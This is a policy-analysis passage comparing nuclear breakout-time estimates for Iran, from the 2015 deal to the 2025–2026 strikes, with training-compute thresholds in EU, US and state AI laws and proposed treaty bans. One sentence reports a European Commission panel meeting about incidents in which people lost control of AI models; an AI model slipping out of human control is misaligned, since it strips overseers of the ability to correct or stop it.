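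Five days later, President Obama explained the purpose of the one-year breakout time. He said in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015) that the United States would have more than a year to respond if Iran expelled the inspectors and raced for a bomb. By July, Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* described breakout time as "a measure of merit" and one of the most compelling arguments for the final text. It added that Iran's breakout time using plutonium would be far longer than a year, potentially decades.

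Negotiators used the breakout estimate to decide how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran could keep, and different estimates would probably have led to different limits. The estimate is less likely to have determined whether the administration wanted a deal at all, because Obama thought that bombing would set Iran back by only a few years and make it race for a weapon, and that more sanctions would lead back to the same choice. Kerry's testimony suggests that the one-year breakout time was not a strict minimum. Minutes showing that American negotiators had rejected an otherwise acceptable offer because it fell a month or two short would be good evidence against this.

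### The same year as an argument against the deal

Netanyahu used the American figure against the deal a month before Obama presented the framework. Speaking to Congress on 3 March 2015, he said Iran's breakout time would be "very short", about a year by the American assessment and even less by Israel's. Satloff, in *Netanyahu Speech Reveals U.S.-Israel Gaps on Iran and the Middle East*, thought the remark might be an early sign of a serious dispute between the two countries' intelligence services. But Netanyahu's argument did not depend on the lower Israeli figure. He said that inspectors document violations but don't stop them, and that North Korea had expelled its inspectors and gone on to build a bomb.

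Netanyahu objected more to what would happen when the limits expired. In excerpts published in The Iran Primer's *Netanyahu Speech* (2015), he said Iran's supreme leader wanted 190,000 centrifuges, and that Iran could then make the fuel for an entire arsenal in weeks without breaking any rule.

Obama conceded much of this in the interview where he defended the one-year figure. He said that by years 13 to 15, Iran might have advanced centrifuges and its breakout time could have shrunk "almost down to zero". Republicans soon cited the remark. John Boehner, the speaker of the House, called the deal a direct threat to peace and security, according to BTPM (2015), an American public broadcaster. A State Department spokeswoman said she had no specific breakout time for those later years.

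The two leaders largely agreed about the estimates but compared them with different alternatives. Obama compared a breakout time of a year with the existing two or three months. He concluded that the deal would provide more than a decade of safety, after which a later president would have the same military options and know more about Iran's programme. Netanyahu compared a year with what he thought further pressure could achieve, which was a much smaller programme with limits that lasted until Iran changed its behaviour. They disagreed about whether Iran would ever have accepted such terms, which a breakout estimate could not show.

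In 2012 Netanyahu wanted military action if Iran crossed a line set a few months or weeks before it would have enough material for a bomb. He said the line would give sanctions and diplomacy time to make Iran dismantle its programme altogether. In 2015 he called a year too short, but he was then judging a settlement he would have to live with. His aim was the same in both speeches, which suggests that he used the estimates mainly to support it.

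President Trump's withdrawal from the deal is a clearer case. On 8 May 2018 he said that even if Iran fully complied, it could "still be on the verge of a nuclear breakout" within a short time. The official text, the Trump administration's *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), gives no figure. American intelligence put the breakout time at about a year, as it had when the deal began. Trump may have meant the years after the limits expired, but the centrifuge limits that kept the breakout time at a year had more than seven years left.

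Trump also had reasons for leaving the deal that did not depend on breakout estimates. He objected that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and that it had given Iran money. He had threatened to leave in October 2017 and again in January 2018, and Sherman, Greenberg and Kruzel (2018) point out that the withdrawal advanced a campaign promise. No change in the breakout estimate prompted the decision.

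### Iran advertises how close it is

Iran had usually played down any interest in nuclear weapons. That changed after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza spread to Iran's allies. Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) follows what Iran did with its nuclear programme from then until January 2025, using public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials.

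In November 2023 Iran returned to a faster rate of producing 60% enriched uranium. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said in a television interview that Iran had already achieved deterrence without building a weapon. A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and suggested that Iran had made the parts.

This seemed to work at first. The United States declined to seek a censure of Iran at the IAEA's Board in November 2023 and March 2024, and persuaded its European allies not to seek one either. Western diplomats told Brewer that Washington feared Iran would respond by expanding its programme. Iran-backed militias also attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the Americans first retaliated, and the American strikes that followed were limited until a militia killed three American soldiers in January 2024.

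Brewer does not attribute all of this restraint to the nuclear programme. The Biden administration wanted to prevent a regional war in any case, which made it easy to influence with such threats. There is little sign that the threats ever restrained Israel.

Iran's threats became explicit in April 2024. Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria on 1 April, and Iran replied with more than 300 missiles and drones. While Iran waited for Israel to respond, the general responsible for protecting its nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel then struck air-defence equipment near one of the sites but did not strike the site itself. Iranian leaders may have concluded that the warning had worked.

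Over the following months Iran lost most of what had protected the programme. Israel destroyed much of the armed movement Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and in October 2024 it bombed Iranian missile factories and air defences. Iran's own missile attacks had done little damage. Iranian officials now made far fewer threats to build a bomb, although the danger of an attack was greater than in April. That October Eslami even stressed how slow leaving the NPT would be. Meanwhile Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Officials were evidently adjusting their statements to the risk of being bombed, rather than to any change in how quickly they could produce the material.

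From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies saw Iranian scientists secretly doing research that could help them build a nuclear weapon. By July, American agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, though they still saw no decision to build one. Brewer thinks Iran hoped to make up for its weakened defences by shortening the time it would need to build a weapon. But this gave Israel a stronger reason to attack just as an attack became less risky.

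Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. The sequence of events supports that, but it is only one case, and Iran was losing its allies and air defences at the same time. A state with strong conventional forces might have come just as close to a bomb without being attacked. Brewer also has to infer the beliefs of Iran's leaders from what they said and did, and acknowledges that this is difficult.

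### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in later. Netanyahu had often portrayed Iran as racing for a bomb, but he gave a more modest timeline when defending the attack, saying Iran could have a weapon in a year or "within a few months". His public estimate was no more alarming than that of American agencies, which thought it would take three to six months. The main difference was over whether Iran had begun to act. Brewer reports that both countries' intelligence services believed the supreme leader had not yet ordered a weapon.

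A threat can be imminent because someone is about to carry it out, or merely because they could do so soon. American intelligence on Iran supported only the second. Supporters of the attack could reply that the distinction had little practical value by then, since Iran was already working on some of the remaining steps and might finish before anyone learned of an order. Brewer agrees that decision-makers could see it that way.

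Breakout time does not explain why Israel attacked in June 2025, because Iran had already been within weeks of having enough material for a bomb in October 2023. In between, Iran had expanded its weapon-related research and lost much of its ability to retaliate, and Israel had come to fear that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles. Above all, the United States no longer objected. The Biden administration had urged Israel not to hit the nuclear sites when Israel reportedly considered doing so in October 2024, but the next president was willing to approve the attack. Brewer thinks that approval was probably crucial.

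The short breakout time still mattered as a background condition, since Israel would have had much less reason to attack a programme that was years from producing a bomb. Historians would need Israel's internal assessments from late 2024 and early 2025 to tell whether the weapon research was the deciding factor or a justification. If Israel's leaders had settled on an attack before they knew how far the research had gone, the research was mainly a justification.

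The nuclear argument for the second war was weaker. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. The White House spoke of an imminent nuclear threat, but American agencies thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon, longer than before the first war. Gabbard also wrote in her testimony that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment plants. If the estimated time to a bomb had guided the decision, attacking should have seemed less urgent than before.

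The targets also suggest other aims. The Associated Press lists Revolutionary Guard command centres, air defences, missile and drone launch sites and military airfields. Brewer describes the campaign as an attempt to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces, encouraged by Iran's weakness, mass protests early that year and fears that Iran was rebuilding its military.

The one respectable nuclear argument for acting in 2026 was that the first war had not destroyed the 60% enriched uranium and inspectors could no longer check on it. Brewer says the uranium lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs. A government might reasonably have distrusted an estimate of nine months to a year under those conditions. Knowing so little was a reason to worry, but it did not show that a weapon was imminent.

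### Estimates without inspectors

By late 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. The IAEA's confidential report of 13 November put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, but the agency had not been able to verify it since June 2025. The Associated Press reports that the only Iranian facility inspectors had visited since then was the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors can learn almost nothing there about a possible breakout.

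Diplomats told Reuters they believed the enrichment plant at Isfahan was inside a tunnel complex targeted in June 2025, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts and status remained unknown. If the plant is an empty hall, it makes no difference to Iran's breakout time, but if it has working centrifuges and Iran can reach its 60% enriched uranium, the time could be much shorter than the damage elsewhere suggests. Analysts have no inspection results to show which is the case.

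The same problem affects the other inputs to an estimate. Analysts have to assume how much of the uranium Iran can recover and how many centrifuges survived. Because these uncertainties compound, modest uncertainty about each input can produce a very wide range of estimates. The uncertainty also grows with time, because Iran could have moved material or assembled machines in any month since the last inspection. If inspectors return, they will have to check again what is there before anyone can rely on the old figures.

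Governments also have more freedom to choose an estimate that suits them. Supporters of another attack can cite the full 440.9 kilograms and assume that Iran has a hidden plant, while opponents can cite the ruined enrichment halls. When inspectors were checking the stock every month, either claim could have been tested against evidence fairly quickly. Heeley and Gard's argument for accepting a shorter breakout time also depended on that access, so it no longer applies to Iran. The US government has meanwhile offered up to $20 million for information about the programme.

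Iran says it remains committed to inspections but cannot discuss resuming them while President Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. The IAEA has proposed gradual, technical steps and says it could send inspectors back at short notice. Until Iran agrees, other governments will continue to fear nuclear activity they cannot check, and their threats will give Iran a reason to keep refusing.

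## How AI compute thresholds were chosen and what they trigger

When the IAEA chose its significant quantities, it could start from estimates of how much material one bomb requires. Legislators who wanted a number for AI had nothing comparable, because nobody knew how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. They chose powers of ten close to or just above the largest training runs of 2023, and mostly required developers to report and test rather than forbidding anything. These were the main legal thresholds, past and present, in December 2026:

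| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, "general-purpose" model | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | European Commission | In use, not binding |
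| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Published safety information, incident reports | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | State legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |
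| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate bill) | 10^26 operations | Federal testing before release | Congress | Not enacted |

### Europe's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

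*Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, gives the lawmakers' reasons. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the number as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted later. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* adds that the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, and that training one at this level cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. Neither text explains why the threshold is 10^25 rather than half or twice that.

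A developer has to estimate its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set out how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as test results or forecasts of them, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safety measures have made the model harmless, because the Commission regards those measures as a way of managing the risk, not as grounds for an exemption.

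The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to rise as models improve, but the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed until someone changes it. A model trained with slightly more than that could have been among the best in 2023 and be quite ordinary now. The Act would still presume that it was one of the most advanced, and its developer would have to show otherwise.

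When the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, it considers factors such as how many users the model has, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel includes specialists in measuring compute, and according to the Commission, it held a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models.

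These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the guidelines, the higher amount applies. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

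### How developers count

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H each chip's maximum speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the developer achieves on average.

The second starts from the model. For most large language models, a good approximation is:

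C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. The formula multiplies by six because training on each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. In the Commission's example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An estimate may be off by up to 30%.

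Deciding which computation belongs in the total is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard and published estimates usually cover only the last big run of pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The EU also requires developers to count later fine-tuning and the computation they used to generate private training data, including any data they threw away. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of "parent" models used in distillation, a method in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one.

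The distillation rule leaves a sizeable gap, because a developer could train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one and leave the large model's training compute out of the smaller one's total. The rule is still defensible as a first filter, since the same test applies to the large model if the developer puts it on the market, and the Commission can designate the smaller one if it is very capable.

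According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission wanted to spare the many firms that make small adaptations from these duties.

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission explained this choice in more detail than lawmakers explained the 10^25 threshold. The Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, so the Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

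Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after concluding that several of its smaller examples were research models from universities and non-profits, not typical of the models the Act was meant to cover. The final figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it has unusually broad abilities.

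### The American numbers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order did not explain either figure, but the lower one is consistent with the fact that biological tools can be risky at a much smaller size.

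No model known at the time had reached 10^26, so the order targeted future models. Both figures were interim, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with technical definitions and keep those up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised any definitions.

California's legislature used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Critics feared that computation would become so cheap that start-ups would eventually exceed the threshold, and legislators added a second condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. The bill also treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law focused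 on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which again uses 10^26. His objection to SB 1047 also applies to the new law, but SB 53 requires much less of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information. The California Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines these as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in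 damage.

Under California law, every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers.

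New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a model that met these tests if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed much of the gap the EU left open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and a revenue test of $500 million replaced the cost test.

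Training-cost and revenue tests both keep small companies out. A cost test also gradually exempts models that match today's best, because the same training becomes cheaper every year. Under a revenue test, a rich company stays covered however cheap training becomes, while a small company with an equally capable model has lighter duties or none. Revenue is a very weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, though it does indicate which companies can afford the paperwork.

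Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would bar developers from releasing those models unless they took part in the testing. Crossing the threshold would therefore have greater consequences than under any of the state laws.

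### Pressure to raise Europe's number

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act, proposing voluntary codes instead. They failed, and the debate shifted to the compute threshold. By July 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

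A compute threshold that covers dozens of unremarkable models costs their developers money and takes up time that regulators could spend on the few models that matter most. Governments that want to protect local firms can therefore want the threshold raised, and so can scientists who worry about catastrophe. The two groups would probably disagree about how far to raise it and about how regulators should catch a dangerous model that fell below the new threshold.

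### Treaty proposals that would ban training

Some researchers want an international agreement that forbids training AI models with more than a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing such agreements. Four of the proposals specify limits.

Scher and co-authors (2025) propose the lowest limits, which are meant to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23, and would monitor runs above 10^22. They would also monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip), a tiny fraction of what a large training run uses. Al Ramiah and co-authors would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Two separate proposals, one by Miotti and co-authors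 and one by Aguirre, would require a licence above 10^25 and ban training only above 10^27.

At 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to notify the Commission under EU law, apply for a licence under two of the proposals, and stop under the other two. The four proposals' ban thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which reflects how much risk each group would accept more than any measurement of where danger begins.

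Scher and co-authors' ceiling is below the compute used to train models that companies had already released. Such a low limit makes more sense for a lasting ban than for a regulatory filter, because models under the ceiling will become more capable over time if training methods improve. It would also forbid many ordinary commercial models that have shown no sign of becoming superintelligent. Scher and co-authors would accept this because they think the alternative could be human extinction, but a reader who considers extinction very unlikely will find the ceiling far too low. A ceiling of 10^27 would block far fewer useful projects, but licensing officials would have to recognise a dangerous model below the ceiling before anyone trains it.

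Miotti and co-authors also propose limiting a computing centre's speed to 10^19 operations a second, as does Aguirre, with a limit of 10^20. Much like the cap on centrifuges in the Iran deal, a speed limit would give inspectors more time to notice a violation, because an operator who broke the rules would need longer to reach the forbidden total.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a lower limit is harder to enforce, because more people have enough chips to break it and a small hidden facility looks like any other building. The EU's rules for counting compute would also need tightening before a treaty could use them. An error of 30% hardly matters when the result is a notification to the European Commission, but it could decide whether a training run near a treaty's limit was legal. Developers would also have far more reason to exploit the exclusion for distillation if exceeding the limit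 meant they had to stop.

### The case for a filter, and Hooker's case against it

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for using compute as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reached much the same conclusion in 2025 and recommended that every threshold come with a way of updating it. The article adds that laws often refer vaguely to "advanced" systems, whereas developers would know from a compute threshold whether they are covered. Courts could also use compute, for instance when deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. The article also argues that better methods will eventually let many more people train models as capable as today's best, but the biggest developers usually get there first. If regulators watch those developers closely, others may have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

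Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. Her argument has four main parts:

- The relationship between compute and capability is unstable. Small recent models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before.
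- Developers can improve a model after training, for example by letting it use tools or reason at greater length, and this adds little or nothing to its training compute.
- Compute is harder to count than it sounds, because training has many stages and developers reuse one another's models and data.
- Governments published no scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over other numbers.

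Hooker suggested keeping thresholds but making them relative, so that regulators would examine the models that used the most compute in a given period. She also suggested combining compute with other measures of risk.

Events since then have supported much of this. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, a legal news service, that large numbers of models had probably passed the EU's threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The EU guidelines and SB 53 partly address her point about counting by including training after the main run, but they still don't count the computation a model uses while answering questions. The published reasons for choosing 10^25 and 10^26 are also as limited as when she wrote.

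Her argument is strongest against a law whose only test is a fixed number. It is weaker against the EU's system, where the Commission can cover a capable model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it, provided its staff have the time and evidence. A relative threshold would also suit the Act better than 10^25 does, because the Act already defines high-impact capability by comparison with the most advanced models. But developers would then find it harder to predict whether a planned model was covered, and that predictability was one of the main reasons for choosing compute.

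### Who can revise the numbers

The IAEA called its detection goals provisional but has kept the same plutonium and uranium quantities ever since. EU lawmakers called 10^25 an initial threshold and gave the Commission a clearer duty to revise it. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments block it.

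As far as the official record shows, the Commission has not used this power. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments on a revision that September, but by April 2026 it still hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected dozens of models to cross the threshold within months.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the amendment addressed problems such as missing technical standards and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission has changed only the lower threshold for general-purpose models, and it did so between the draft and final guidelines, before anyone had to comply.

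California's procedure is weaker. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, partly because growing compute could bring more developers under the law than legislators intended. But Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the department only makes recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature, so nobody knows yet whether legislators will act on them. New York's legislature would also have to amend its statute. The Secretary of Commerce could update the federal threshold until the order was revoked.

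Leaving the IAEA's significant quantities unchanged saves governments the cost of more inspections. But leaving the EU's threshold at 10^25 FLOP means the law covers more models each year, because training runs keep growing. Companies and the governments that support them therefore have a reason to demand a change, so the EU threshold may be more likely to be revised than the significant quantities ever were.

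Changing the threshold would solve only part of the problem, because any fixed number will cover some ordinary models that used a lot of compute and miss some efficient ones like DeepSeek's. Nuclear regulators could reduce such errors by setting a separate value for each material, because a material's physical properties don't change. The Commission has no such fixed categories, so it has to designate or exempt models one at a time when the 10^25 threshold misclassifies them.

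## Why computing power is harder to count on than nuclear material

Knowledge of bomb design has spread since the IAEA chose its significant quantities, but the physics has not changed. A weapon still needs fissile material, and a kilogram of plutonium is no more useful now than it was in the 1970s. AI developers, by contrast, need less training compute every year to reach the same capability, and nobody knows of a minimum.

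### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published Anson Ho's review of the existing figures, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess, the latest estimate to cover all of a model's training, was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

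Ho acknowledged that there is only weak evidence of how fast the compute needed to reach a given AI capability is falling. Published estimates, including their error margins, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few tests stay difficult long enough for researchers to compare models released years apart. Ho still thought a fall of several times a year was well supported, because quite different methods point to it.

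Other recent estimates fall within his range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single capability scale and estimated a sixfold fall each year. Their range was wide, from no fall to fiftyfold, mainly because they had to estimate the effect of extra compute from just three families of Meta's Llama models.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suggested that the smallest amount of compute with which anyone has matched a given level of capability falls about twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could restrain AI development. His measure is more relevant to a threshold, which has to cover anyone who can reproduce a dangerous capability, including developers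 far behind the leaders.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, replied that Scher's method was unreliable. In one version of the analysis, the rates for different capability levels ranged from almost no improvement to more than 19,000-fold a year. But Shah agreed that threefold a year, long the standard estimate, was too low for this kind of progress, so the dispute was about how much higher the rate is. That remains unsettled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that published estimates of efficiency gains still differ by an order of magnitude.

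Even the old figure, a threefold yearly drop in the computing power needed to train an equally capable model, would quickly undermine a fixed threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 two years later. A threshold set just below the first training run would miss the second by a wide margin, although the two models would be equally capable.

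*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit set low partly as "a buffer against algorithmic progress". If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a tenfold margin lasts only one year. The proposal would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, a restriction with no equivalent in IAEA safeguards.

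Low thresholds might stay effective for longer than these rates imply. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the measured gains may come from developers using more compute, because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In an experiment that Ho describes, the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Someone training a small model below a threshold might therefore benefit much less than the headline rates suggest.

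Relying on this would be unwise because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, a hundred thousand times more compute. They also did not account for better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress.

### What the FLOP count leaves out

A training FLOP count is an incomplete guide to a model's capability even on the day a developer reports it, because it leaves out the compute used at inference. A reader of Scher's post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same training compute, scored 41 on an index of ten tests when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned at length first.

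Scher's comparison of two Qwen models shows how developers can shift computation from training to inference (running the model). The newer model came out seven and a half months after the older one, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it cost more to run, because it produced many more tokens for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them imposes an obligation based on inference.

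Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so the same amount of compute could run more agents than a year earlier.

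How much this matters depends on how much inference a dangerous task would take. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a task needs a great deal of inference, only large computing centres could supply it, and inspectors might already be watching those. Scher expects most tasks to cost little compared with what a determined attacker could afford. If he is right, people without access to a large computing centre could get dangerous results from a model trained below the threshold.

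A distilled model's FLOP count can also leave out the training of the model it learned from. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Recent figures are harder to find because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate of sixfold a year. A cruder check in their appendix, which Scher says included them, gave a median of about tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold. That range is so wide that the difference between sixfold and tenfold is weak evidence of how much distillation contributes.

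A regulator who supervises the largest models has some control over distillation, but that control weakens once a developer publishes a large model for anyone to download.

Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. More extensive work after pre-training can matter more than the size of the original run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on work after pre-training and used a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the *Rosetta Stone* scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, so a regulator who ranked them by training compute would have placed the lower-scoring model first. The gap between their scores is about as large as a year of progress among the leading models.

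A finished model resembles partly enriched uranium in that most of the work is already done and a little more can make a large difference. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but evaluators have no comparable way to measure how much more capable a model would become with further training.

### What an inspector could count

IAEA inspectors measure the same material that would go into a weapon. Inspectors checking an AI treaty would mostly count chips, but the danger would come from the finished model's parameters, or weights. The weights are a computer file, and the chips that produced them can do other work as soon as training ends.

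| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | Reactors consume or transform it | Very little, so the chip can start another job at once | None |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires an advanced factory | Quick and almost free |
| What inspectors can check | Amount and composition | Number and location, and with monitoring, current work | Whether a known copy exists, but not whether there are others |

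An inspector who returns to a sealed uranium store after a year can expect to find the same amount, but the total FLOP that a set of chips has performed grows for as long as they run. According to Scher and co-authors, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and they can perform another 10^22 the following week. Counting chips therefore shows how fast a developer could reach a threshold, but not whether it has already done so.

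Chips also keep no physical trace of their past work, whereas inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is. Inspectors would have to monitor chips during use or rely on records that they could test afterwards.

Model weights are even harder to control. Barnett notes that the weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch very small groups of chips as well as large ones. Barnett argues that governments should prevent such models from being trained, because controlling their use afterwards would be much harder.

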